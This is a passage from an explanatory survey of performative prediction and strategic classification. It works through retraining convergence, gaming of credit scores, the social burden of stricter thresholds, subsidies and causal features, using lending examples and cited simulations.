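Two more numbers describe the loss function. The first, γ, is its minimum curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. When γ is high, only a large change in the data can move the best fit far. The second, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change, so it also limits how strongly altered data can affect the fit. If the parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, and the refitted parameters shift by at most εβ/γ.

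The main theorem says that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ* and retraining converges to it. After t rounds,

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

The distance thus shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. Mathematicians call this a linear rate, although the distance falls exponentially.

In a simple example, a lender predicts its customers' average deposits next month, in thousands of shillings, and offers higher credit limits when the prediction is higher. Customers deposit an average of 10 plus ε times the prediction. With squared error as the loss, the best fit is the average, so each retrained estimate equals 10 plus ε times the last one. For this loss β equals γ, so the cutoff is ε = 1.

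| Sensitivity ε | Estimates, starting from 0 | What happens | Rounds to come within 1% of the stable estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0, 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | Approaches 100 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0, 10, 19.9, 29.7, 39.4 | Approaches 1,000 | 459 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Diverges | Never |

With ε = 1.2 the stable estimate is −50, but every round of retraining moves the lender's estimate further from it. The estimates would eventually stop growing because real customers would run out of money to deposit, which the formula ignores.

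The table also shows how slow convergence can be even when it is guaranteed. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the shrinking factor approaches 1. At ε = 0.9, a lender that retrained every month would need almost four years to converge, and by then customers, prices and competitors would have changed for other reasons. The theorem therefore matters most for lenders well below the cutoff.

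### Why each assumption matters

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. The deposit example with ε at or above 1 is a version of their counterexample for high sensitivity.

A more extreme case is a sudden jump in behaviour. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model's estimate is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining never converges because no estimate is stable. The estimates alternate between 1 and 0, each with the maximum squared error of 1, whereas an estimate fixed at 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25.

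The theorem also requires strong convexity, which means that the loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least γ everywhere. Suppose the loss is a straight line in θ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is εθ. A straight line has no lowest point in the middle, so each refit moves θ to one end of the range. That flips the sign of the outcome, so the next refit moves θ to the other end. This happens for every ε above zero, however weakly people respond. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the gain from each refit has to outweigh the shift in the data that the refit causes, and without enough curvature it may not.

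Smoothness, the condition that β describes, rules out kinks in the loss. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss with a kink under which the estimates alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε). With ε = 0.1 the second value is −5, and a smaller ε makes the swings larger.

These are all worst cases, built to make the method fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions is not met, though it may still do so.

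### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on 18,357 records from a public credit dataset, 45% of them from people who had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. The label and the other features, such as age, stayed fixed. The lender used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex.

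Applicants wanted a low predicted risk of default, and the penalty for manipulating their features grew with the square of the change. Each applicant's best response was to shift a feature by −ε times its weight. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. With only two features, a small ε led to a stable model close to the performative optimum, while a large ε made the model oscillate.

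The theorem's cutoff for ε was at most 0.027, because the penalty set γ at about 0.054 and β was at least 2. At that level, a feature with a weight of 1 moves by less than 3% of its standard deviation. Of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried for full retraining, only ε = 0.01 was below the cutoff. They also tried a method in which the lender takes one small step towards the new best fit in each round instead of going all the way. Every value of ε they tried was above this method's own cutoff, but the method still converged for the small values. So the cutoff seems cautious in practice, at least for a model like this.

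The simulated applicants all had the same manipulation cost and moved by the same amount, so the simulation left out the differences in gaming ability that matter in Frankel and Kartik's model.

The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. For a lender with a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets close to the stable model if ε is below half the usual cutoff and the sample is large enough. But the sample their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of values recorded per person. With 20 values, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample by about a million. No lender could meet this requirement, though retraining may work with far less data.

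### Neural networks and newer guarantees

Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the 2020 theorem, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This is more realistic for gaming, because two networks with very different parameters can give every applicant the same score, and applicants would then have no reason to respond to them differently. Under this assumption, retraining can converge to a stable network without convexity in the parameters, but people's sensitivity must still be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

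*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning algorithm with low regret reaches a form of performative stability, with no limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. An algorithm has low regret if it does nearly as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight. The proof extends to several decision-makers whose models affect one another's data, as might happen when many lenders score the same borrowers.

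In the jump example above, suppose the lender averages all the outcomes so far instead of using only the latest one. Its estimates are then 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on towards 1/2, and the squared error falls from 1 towards 0.25. No estimate is stable, but the estimates stop swinging widely. The guarantee compares the lender's models only on the data it actually collected, so a quite different model might have drawn a different response and done better.

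The recent paper *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* examines whether a lender can also rely on conformal prediction at the stable point. This method gives a range for each prediction and guarantees that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time. The same factor determines whether retraining converges and whether these guarantees are achievable after repeated retraining. Another recent paper, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the study of stability to language models trained on generated text.

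Most of this theory assumes the decision-maker sees a label for everyone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases where the decisions themselves cause some labels to be missing, as in lending.

### Stable models can be inaccurate

In the deposit example with ε = 0.5, the stable estimate of 20 is also exactly right, because every customer deposits 20. Suppose instead that half of the customers raise their deposits by a full unit for every unit of the prediction, and the other half don't respond to it. The average response is the same, so retraining still leads to 20. But the first half deposit 30 and the others deposit 10, so the lender is wrong by 10 about every customer, and its average squared error is 100.

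If the lender predicted 10 instead, half of its customers would deposit 10 and half would deposit 20. It would be right about the first group and wrong by 10 about the second, for an average squared error of 50. Predicting 10 is the performative optimum. Like Frankel and Kartik's weight of 0.59, it is hard to stick to, because the average deposit in the lender's records would be 15.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), by John Miller, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and looks for ways to find the optimum directly. Perdomo and colleagues had already proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The gap is therefore small when people hardly respond to the model, but the limit is too loose to guarantee a small gap when they respond strongly.

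Finding the optimum is harder than finding a stable model. Retraining only requires the lender to fit the data it has, while the optimum depends on how people would respond to models it has never deployed. Perdomo and colleagues also show that performative risk can be dome-shaped even when the loss is bowl-shaped and ε is below the cutoff. A lender that improved its model in small steps could then move away from the optimum.

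### Retraining that goes in circles

When people game a model, retraining tends to overshoot. If the model gives a signal heavy weight, people inflate the signal and it becomes less informative, so the refitted model gives it less weight. People then stop inflating it, it becomes informative again, and the next model raises its weight.

Frankel and Kartik's model of a single signal makes this easy to calculate. When natural actions and gaming ability vary equally, the weight that best fits data gathered under a weight β is 1/(1 + β²). (As in the last section, β is the weight on the signal, not smoothness.) Starting from a weight of 1, retraining gives 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, approaching the stable value of 0.68. If gaming ability has ten times the variance, the formula becomes 1/(1 + 10β²), and the weight ends up alternating between 0.89 and 0.11 instead of settling.

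Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, give a more dramatic example with three signals and 10,000 simulated people. The first signal predicts the outcome best but is also the easiest to game. Half of the people, chosen at random, can game the signals at a tenth of the others' cost. They fitted an ordinary linear regression to ungamed data, then repeatedly let people respond and refitted the model to the new data, more than a thousand times in all.

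The first rule gives the first signal a weight of 3. People who can game the signals easily raise that signal by about 30 times its natural standard deviation, which adds about 90 to their predicted outcome. This distortion makes the first signal look useless, so the refitted rule drops it and puts heavy weights on the other two. People then game those two and leave the first alone, so it looks like an excellent predictor again at the next refit.

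Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, repeat the exercise with one difference, which is that each refit uses the data from all earlier rounds. The two methods give these squared losses after people have responded:

| Rule | Refitted to the last round only | Refitted to all past rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rule, from ungamed data | 4,198 | 4,198 |
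| Second | 1,491 | 1,491 |
| Third | 4,215 | 10.1 |
| Fourth | 1,488 | 8.6 |
| 1,001st | 8,401 | 7.2 |
| 1,002nd | 1,101 | 7.2 |

A strategy-robust rule has a loss of 6.86, compared with 0.25 for ordinary regression if nobody gamed. Given the simulation's settings, a rule that ignores all three signals and predicts the average for everyone would have a loss of about 10. Refitting to the last round alone is therefore over a hundred times worse than ignoring the signals. The strategy-robust rule recovers only about a third of the accuracy that the signals offered before anyone gamed them.

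The lender in this simulation would also get little warning from its usual tests. Each refitted rule in the left-hand column has a loss below 2 on the data used to fit it, and the failure appears only after deployment.

Using all past data nearly solves the problem, because the combined records show what happens when people game each signal. After two disastrous rounds, the lender does about 5% worse than with the strategy-robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings to show how much damage gaming can do, and real people can't usually inflate a signal by 30 standard deviations. The strategy-robust rule was also given the true distribution of manipulation costs, which real lenders don't know.

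Moving only part of the way to each new fit can also stop the swings. In the single-signal model that alternates between 0.89 and 0.11, a lender that moved halfway each time would settle at about 0.39 within a few rounds. This doesn't help if each round pushes the model further in the same direction. In the deposit example with ε = 1.2, moving halfway gives 0, 5, 10.5 and 16.6, which still diverges, but more slowly.

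Björkegren and colleagues ran another simulation with more realistic responses, based on manipulation costs they had estimated in a field experiment in Kenya. They repeatedly refitted a LASSO model, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, to predict people's income and intelligence test scores. After about four rounds, retraining did almost as well as the strategy-robust rule. Its performance then declined slightly for income, while for intelligence the model eventually became less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

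A similar pattern appears in the single-signal model with equal variances, where the loss goes from 1.00 to 0.31, 0.45, 0.29 and 0.36 before approaching 0.32. The third refit happens to put the weight close to the optimum, and further retraining moves it away, towards the stable point. Something similar may have happened in the Kenyan simulation. A lender that wanted to stop at the best round would have to compare the results of each version after deployment, which take weeks or months to arrive when the label is repayment.

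Gaming can improve accuracy if the people the decision-maker wants to reward are also the best at gaming. In another simulation from the appendix, ordinary regression had a loss of 24.6 before anyone responded and 20.5 afterwards, because inflated signals helped to identify the right people. When the wrong people were better at gaming, the loss rose to 80.1. A strategy-robust rule that accounted for which people were better at gaming reduced the loss to 10.4 in the first case and 29.5 in the second.

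### Who adapts faster

In these simulations, people finish responding before the decision-maker refits its model. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* They argue that the side that updates more slowly effectively moves first, because the other side has time to adapt fully to each update.

If a spam filter stays in place for many months, for example, spammers do best to write messages that get past that filter. The filter's owner leads and the spammers follow, as in the usual models. But if the owner retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages only once a week, beating the current filter is of little use. Spammers do better to choose messages that will still work well after the filter has adjusted to them, which makes them the leaders.

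Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have acted first and made the pricing algorithm react to them. Prices on these platforms rise automatically when few drivers are available. Zrnic and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers coordinating to log off, wait for the price to surge, and log back on.

The main result is that a decision-maker can choose who leads by choosing how often to update. If it updates more slowly than its subjects adapt, the process tends towards the best outcome the decision-maker can achieve by moving first. If it updates faster, the process tends towards the best outcome the subjects can achieve by moving first.

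Both sides can prefer the subjects to lead. In one of the paper's examples, a lender uses linear regression and subjects can shift their features by up to a fixed amount. With one feature, a true coefficient of 1 and a maximum shift of 2, the formulas give the following results, where the loss excludes unavoidable noise.

| Who moves first | Lender's weight on the feature | How far subjects shift it | Subjects' gain | Lender's loss |
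| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Subjects | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the lender moves first, it expects people to shift the feature as far as they can, so it gives the feature little weight. When people move first, they know that more gaming will lower the weight, so they shift the feature half as much. They gain more than when the lender moves first, and the lender gets better data.

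Zrnic and colleagues similarly prove that, for logistic regression when only unqualified people game, neither side does worse if the subjects lead. In their 50,000-round simulations, both sides clearly benefited from the subjects leading when people could shift their features a lot and no more than half of them were qualified. When people could shift them less, or when 90% were qualified, who led made no difference in the long run.

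This argument fits lending poorly because the model treats the subjects as a group that chooses its level of gaming together. One borrower among a million has almost no effect on the lender's next model, so she has no reason to limit her gaming. If every borrower reasoned like this, they would all shift the feature by 2 and the lender would go back to a weight of 0.2. The theory fits drivers who can agree to log off at the same time better than it fits borrowers who have never met. The linear example also depends on the lender's model having no constant term. With a constant, the model could subtract a shift that was the same for everyone.

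A lender that leads without knowing how people will respond has to find its best rule by deploying slightly altered models and watching the results. Under the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the guaranteed limit on average excess loss falls with the fourth root of the number of deployments, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many deployments. Each version also has to stay in place long enough for people to adapt to it. An online platform might manage thousands of these trials, but a lender can't, because it has to wait months to see whether people repay.

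### Slow, partial and noisy responses

People who adapt slowly make retraining steadier but slower to settle. In the deposit example with ε = 0.5, if customers move only halfway to their new level of deposits before each retraining, the estimates starting from 10 go 12.5, 14.4 and 15.8, instead of 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They take 14 rounds instead of 6 to come within 1% of the stable estimate. In this example, slow customers have the same effect as a lender that moves only halfway to each new fit.

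When customers adapt slowly, a model can look more settled than it is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that practitioners stop retraining once the updates fall below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender's estimate just before an update of that size would be 1 away from the stable value if customers adapt at once, and 2 away if they go only halfway.

Partial responses do less harm to a lender searching for its best rule. Zrnic and colleagues show that the lender's guarantee keeps the same rate even if people never fully adapt to any one model, provided that they continue from where they left off when the next one arrives. If people started afresh each time, the errors could add up in proportion to the number of deployments. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also covers processes in which people's behaviour depends on earlier models as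 well as the latest one.

People may also misjudge the rule. Zrnic and colleagues mention a model in which people respond to a slightly distorted version of the deployed rule, and note that it captures imperfect behaviour but not the pace of learning. Björkegren and colleagues consider people with noisy beliefs about a linear score. If those beliefs are right on average and people don't mind risk, uncertainty leaves the average amount of gaming unchanged. Individual responses will presumably vary more, though, which adds noise to the signals. People who dislike risk game less when they are unsure what the rule rewards, so a vague rule can reduce gaming.

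None of these models predicts how long people take to discover a weakness. Gradual adaptation gives the lender a chance to notice a problem while it is small, but Björkegren and colleagues warn that when learning is noisy or slow, a system can also fail suddenly once people work out how to exploit it. A score that has been accurate for a year may be hard to game, or people may not yet have found the right signal to manipulate. The lender's accuracy figures would look the same in both cases.

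## Models of who pays and when a score prompts real improvement

A lender that raises its threshold to keep out people who game the score also makes honest applicants pay more to get in. Most of the models above judge a rule only by the decision-maker's errors. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, also measure what the rule costs applicants. They note that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to raise their scores. Their social burden takes the lowest manipulation cost that would get each qualified person accepted, and averages it over all qualified people:

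social burden = average over qualified people x of [ min c(x, y) over all accepted y ].

In the threshold example, each added point costs 0.5. With a threshold of 8, the half of qualified people who score between 6 and 8 need to spend 0.5 on average to reach it. The other half spend nothing, so the social burden is 0.25.

### Why accuracy raises the burden

Milli and colleagues prove that if a lender's rule does better than the ordinary rule when people respond to it, it also imposes a higher social burden. They assume that it costs people nothing to look less qualified, and that looking more qualified costs more the bigger the change they have to make.

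1. Every rule works like a threshold. As with the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, only the cheapest accepted profile matters, and here that is the one with the lowest chance of belonging to a qualified person. The rule therefore lets in the same people, at the same cost, as a threshold set at that chance.
2. Better accuracy requires a higher threshold. The ordinary rule accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. A lower threshold would only let in more people who are probably unqualified.
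3. A higher threshold costs qualified people more. Nobody's cost falls when the threshold rises. If accuracy has changed, the new threshold must have shut out some people who got in before. Every profile has some chance of belonging to a qualified person, so some qualified people now face a higher cost.

The social burden added by a given gain in accuracy depends on where the threshold starts. In the example, moving the threshold from 6 to 7 cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% and adds about 0.06 to the social burden. Moving it from 7 to 8 cuts the error rate from 10% to zero but adds about 0.19, roughly three times as much. Milli and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who took this burden seriously would usually choose a threshold somewhere between the two extremes.

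Intermediate thresholds can also be easier to keep. At any threshold from 7 to 8, at least half of the people bunched there are qualified, so a lender that refits its model has no reason to move the threshold. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that the thresholds neither side would abandon on its own form a range, with the most accurate threshold at the top.

### When gaming costs some people more

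If a second group has the same size and spread of scores, but each point costs its members 1 instead of 0.5, they will shift their scores by at most one point.

| Threshold | First group: wrong decisions | First group: social burden | Second group: wrong decisions | Second group: social burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 20%, false approvals | 0 | 10%, false approvals | 0 |
| 7 | 10%, false approvals | 0.06 | 0% | 0.13 |
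| 8 | 0% | 0.25 | 10%, false refusals | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 8, the second group's burden is 0.5, twice the first group's. The lender also refuses a quarter of the second group's qualified members, those between 6 and 7, because reaching 8 would cost them more than the loan is worth.

The social burden includes the cost that qualified people who give up would have had to pay. Actual spending alone is misleading. Qualified members of the second group spend 0.125 on average, half as much as those in the first group, because many of them give up. Counting the lost loans as well, the average loss is 0.375 for the second group and 0.25 for the first.

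Milli and colleagues prove that if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, the gap in burden never shrinks as the threshold rises. They give several reasons why costs might differ. For example, they cite research by Heather Antecol, Kelly Bedard and Jenna Stearns on the policy, used by many universities, of letting academics stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth. The research found that gender-neutral versions of this policy widened the gap in tenure rates between men and women. The suggested explanation is that men got more research done during the year.

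A gap can also arise even when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if the qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications. A careful applicant who is not a native speaker may make as many errors as a careless native speaker, so she starts further from the threshold than an equally careful native speaker.

In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, raising the threshold therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black applicants than on creditworthy white ones. The difference in scores comes from real records, but the researchers assumed how hard a point is to gain. The gap in burden grows with the threshold at any shared level of difficulty,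 but its size depends on that level.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines which threshold a lender would choose if it had to use the same one for both groups. In the example, every threshold from 7 to 8 gives the lender an overall error rate of 5%, and any other threshold is worse. Within that range, the lender's only mistakes are false approvals in the first group and false refusals in the second. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their model, even a lender that knows both groups' gaming costs exactly will make only mistakes that favour the group with lower costs, and it can't avoid them without treating the groups differently. The result extends to several features if costs are linear.

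The lender in the example doesn't care where in the range it sets the threshold, because each point costs the same as the last. Hu and colleagues show that, with equal-sized groups, evenly spread features and proportional costs, the lender picks the top of the range if each extra point costs more than the one before, and the bottom if each costs less. At the top, all of its mistakes fall on the disadvantaged group.

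### Subsidies that leave people worse off

An obvious remedy is to subsidise the second group's costs. Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 7 and offers to pay half of what the second group spends. Everyone can now shift by two points, so the lender can raise the threshold to 8 and make no mistakes.

The second group doesn't benefit, because its qualified members were all getting loans already. Someone who scores 7 used to get a loan without doing anything and now has to spend 0.5, even with the subsidy. The group's burden doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. In the first group, people between 5 and 6 lose their loans and qualified people pay more. Nobody in either group gains, so only the lender can benefit.

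Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen when the lender chooses the subsidy and the threshold together to suit itself. In their main example, the lender pays about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs.

| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Mistakes about the advantaged group | Accepts unqualified people from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Mistakes about the disadvantaged group | None | Refuses qualified people from 0.3 to 0.348 |
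| Wrong decisions overall | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Cost of acceptance for a disadvantaged applicant at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The harm comes from the higher threshold. If the lender in the simpler example had started at 8, the same subsidy would have brought loans to the quarter of qualified people it was refusing. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that a lender offering a subsidy should keep classifying people as it did before. They constructed their cost functions to prove that a subsidy can cause this harm. They also found the harm with linear costs, and when false refusals counted twice as heavily as false approvals, but nobody knows how often real subsidies would cause it.

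### When effort changes the outcome

In all of these models, a person's true quality is fixed, so whatever she puts into raising her score is wasted. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model people who can choose between activities, some of which make them better qualified. The decision-maker sees only the signals these activities produce.

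Suppose a lender scores borrowers on deposits and punctual payments. An hour of careful budgeting adds 1 point to a borrower's deposit score and 2 points to her punctuality score, and makes her more likely to repay. An hour spent moving money in and out of her account adds 3 points to her deposit score and does nothing else. If the lender gives punctuality more weight than deposits, budgeting raises her overall score faster than moving money in and out.

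Suppose she can also arrange short advances from a friend to cover due dates, which adds 4 points to punctuality per hour. Then 20 minutes of passing money around and 30 minutes of arranging advances produce the same signals as an hour of budgeting, so no choice of weights will make budgeting worthwhile. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, no rule can prompt honest effort if some mix of other activities produces equally good signals with less effort. They also prove that if any reasonable rule can prompt a given kind of effort, a simple linear score can too. So this lender needs a better signal, such as a record of transfers received just before due dates, more than a cleverer formula.

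Repeated tests can encourage real improvement. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of tests with rising thresholds and rewards, much as a lender might raise credit limits in steps. Part of any real improvement lasts until the next test, while people have to repeat their gaming each time. Suppose raising a score by one point takes 2 units of effort through improvement or 1 through gaming, and 80% of improvement carries over. Gaming takes less effort for a single test. But to hold a score steady, an honest borrower has to replace only 20% of her improvement each time, which takes 0.4 units of effort per point, while a borrower who games the test needs 1 unit per point every time.

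Huang and colleagues show that when the thresholds rise in suitably small steps, someone who never games can do better in the long run than someone who never improves. Under other sequences, gaming does better, and completely unqualified people reach high levels. The comparison also depends on the costs and rate of fading that the researchers chose.

### Why a lender needs to know causes

A lender that wants to reward improvement has to know which behaviour makes borrowers more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, proves that designing a scoring rule to encourage such behaviour requires solving a problem of cause and effect.

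Suppose a lender's records show that savers repay more often. Saving may help people repay by giving them money to cover bad months, or a steady job may lead people both to save and to repay, while saving itself makes no difference. The records could look identical in both cases, but rewarding saving would improve repayment only in the first. A method that always found the right scoring rule would therefore have to distinguish the two cases, which is impossible from the records alone. The lender also needs an experiment, such as rewarding a random selection of borrowers for saving, or reliable outside knowledge of what causes repayment.

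Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study a lender that already knows what causes repayment. In their example, income affects whether people repay, while education predicts repayment only because social background, which the lender can't see, affects both. They show that under some conditions, a lender using a demanding rule based only on causal features makes no mistakes once people have responded to the rule.

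Suppose applicants with family support can repay if their income score is at least 4, and applicants without it need a 6. The lender sets the threshold at 6, and everyone can raise their income enough to gain at least two points. Everyone who starts between 4 and 6 moves up to 6 and can then repay. Anyone still below 6 started below 4 and would have defaulted. Every decision is correct, and would remain correct if people made more effort than the lender expected, because the extra effort also makes them better borrowers. But applicants with family support who started between 4 and 6 would have repaid without the extra effort, so even this rule imposes a social burden.

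Góis and colleagues add that borrowers may prefer a stricter rule if default hurts them, for instance through the loss of a home. In the threshold example, where quality is fixed and approval is worth 1, their formula implies that raising the threshold from 6 to 8 benefits borrowers as a whole only if the harm from a loan they can't repay is greater than 1. If the stricter rule leads some people to improve instead of gaming, a smaller harm can be enough.

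### What causal features cost in accuracy

Góis and colleagues compare a classifier that uses only causal features with one that uses every feature, when a lender trains each on data from before anyone responded. The causal classifier loses the information in the other features, but the uncertainty about the hidden factor limits how large this loss can be. The classifier that uses every feature has more information at first, but its error can grow without limit as people change features that have no effect on the outcome.

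Which classifier makes fewer mistakes depends on how many people game it. Suppose 100 applicants have the same income and 30 of them would repay. A lender that uses only income does best by refusing them all, which makes 30 mistakes. Now suppose a non-causal signal, such as a monthly rhythm in phone use, appears for 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. If the lender accepts everyone with the signal, it makes 20 mistakes. If a share r of the refused applicants learn to fake the signal, it makes 20 + 50r mistakes. The signal is therefore worth using as long as fewer than one in five of the refused applicants fake it.

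Calling people in a monthly rhythm doesn't make anyone repay a loan, and the same is presumably true of most of the 5,500 phone indicators that Björkegren and Grissen computed. A phone-based lender that followed the advice to drop such indicators would lose most of what made its score better than the credit bureau's, and applicants without a bureau file would lose the main evidence in their favour.

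The advice can also exclude features that people can't game and keep ones that they can. People can't change their age, so dropping it would reduce accuracy without making the score harder to game, whether or not age affects repayment. A causal feature is safe only if the lender records it accurately. Higher income helps people repay, but a borrower who passes the same money through her account several times raises only her recorded income. Góis and colleagues assume in their model that every change to a causal feature is real, so it does not cover this kind of gaming.

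Their main experiments used computer-generated applicants with one causal and one non-causal feature. As people became willing to spend more on changing their features, the best classifier gave the non-causal feature less weight, and eventually none. This supports applying the advice gradually, with the lender reducing the weight on a non-causal signal as gaming becomes more common.

### Simulated improvement

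In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that people who change their features take on the same chance of a good outcome as people who had those features originally. This avoids dividing features into causal and non-causal ones and makes the problem much easier, but it's a strong assumption. It would mean that a shopkeeper whose predicted risk of default falls from 15% to 10% really does have a 10% risk, and that parents who fill an attic with unread books have improved their child's prospects.

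Under this assumption, the best threshold on a single feature lies between the ordinary one and the strategy-robust one, because some people who move up become qualified. Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that the best strategy-robust rule makes no more mistakes than the best ordinary rule, so they recommend it to decision-makers who can't estimate how features relate to outcomes.

They tested their method on several datasets, including FICO records of home-equity credit lines. On those records it got 22.0% of decisions wrong, compared with 32.5% for a strategy-robust classifier and 38.9% for an ordinary one. But they simulated both the responses and the later outcomes using the method's own assumption, so the test estimates what a lender would gain if the assumption were true and provides no evidence that it is. The recommendation also fared badly on law school records, where the strategy-robust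 classifier had an error rate of 30.1% and the ordinary one 5.3%, after both were reweighted for a severe imbalance in the labels. The theorem covers the best possible rules, and a trained classifier can perform much worse than those.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who choose between gaming, improving and doing nothing. Improving takes more resources than gaming but usually raises the score further. In the model, people just below the threshold tend to game, because a small boost is enough, while those further away improve if they have the resources. Raising the threshold can therefore lead some people to improve instead of gaming.

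A simulation used real distributions of FICO scores, in which 34% of Black applicants and 76% of white applicants were qualified at the start. A lender that anticipated people's responses generally set a higher threshold than one that didn't, and more of its unqualified applicants improved.

The researchers then required the lender to accept the same share of each group. To comply, a lender that ignored gaming sharply lowered the threshold for Black applicants. Compared with the same lender without the fairness rule, more Black applicants got in by gaming or without any effort, and fewer improved. Acceptance rates also stopped being equal once people had responded. A lender that anticipated the responses needed only a modest change in the threshold, and more Black applicants became qualified.

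These results probably exaggerate how much people would improve. In the model, anyone unqualified who chooses to improve becomes qualified, even if her score rises only a little. The size of the boosts is also doubtful. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite published figures of 45 to 85 points for improvement and 7 to 45 for gaming, but enter them as 0.45 to 0.85 and 0.07 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual FICO scale runs from 300 to 850, so 45 points is about 8% of its range. If the boosts were several times smaller, many unqualified applicants might respond to a high threshold by giving up instead of improving.

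### Copying people who were accepted

In the models so far, each applicant works out her own response. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that people copy accepted applicants who resemble them. Copying is particularly effective if the lender follows individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people. Anyone who becomes similar enough to an accepted applicant should then be accepted too.

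In simulations, strategy-robust classifiers designed for people who respond independently typically lost 2–4% of their accuracy when people copied one another, and about 1–2% when only half did. Training a classifier to account for copying improved accuracy. On simulated mobile payments, such a classifier was right 86.1% of the time when people copied, compared with 75.9% for one designed for independent responses.

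Copying may also affect who can game a score. In Lv and colleagues' model, a person who can't see any accepted applicant similar to her doesn't change her features. If people mostly know others in their own group, members of a group that the lender has usually refused will have fewer examples to copy, even if they could change their behaviour as easily as anyone else.

### Real records and assumed costs

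Five of these papers use some real data, but none of them measures what it costs people to change a signal.

| Paper | Taken from real records | Assumed or simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milli and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment, by race | Cost per point, and the ratio of costs between groups |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Score distributions and repayment rates, by race | Costs, boosts, responses and the effect of improvement |
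| Shrivastava and colleagues | Features and outcomes before any response | Costs, responses and later outcomes |
| Lv and colleagues | Features and labels in six public datasets | Costs, responses and which peers people can see |
| Góis and colleagues | Feature values, in a supplementary test only | Costs and responses, and all the data in the main tests |

Hu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume costs or the returns to effort instead of measuring them. Some conclusions depend on these assumptions more than others. The trade-off between accuracy and social burden holds for any costs that rise as people try to look more qualified. The unfair pattern of errors in Hu and colleagues' model arises only if one group's costs are at least as high as the other's for every possible change, and the harm from subsidies depends on the exact costs. Björkegren and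 colleagues ran a field experiment in Kenya that, unusually, measured how much people differ in their ability to game.

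## Experiments on how people behave when an algorithm judges them

In most of the models above, people know the rule, or infer it from other people's results, and then respond to it as well as they can. In experiments, people start adapting before they have seen any decisions, and those who know the rule often respond to it badly.

### Adapting to a guess

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a human would. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

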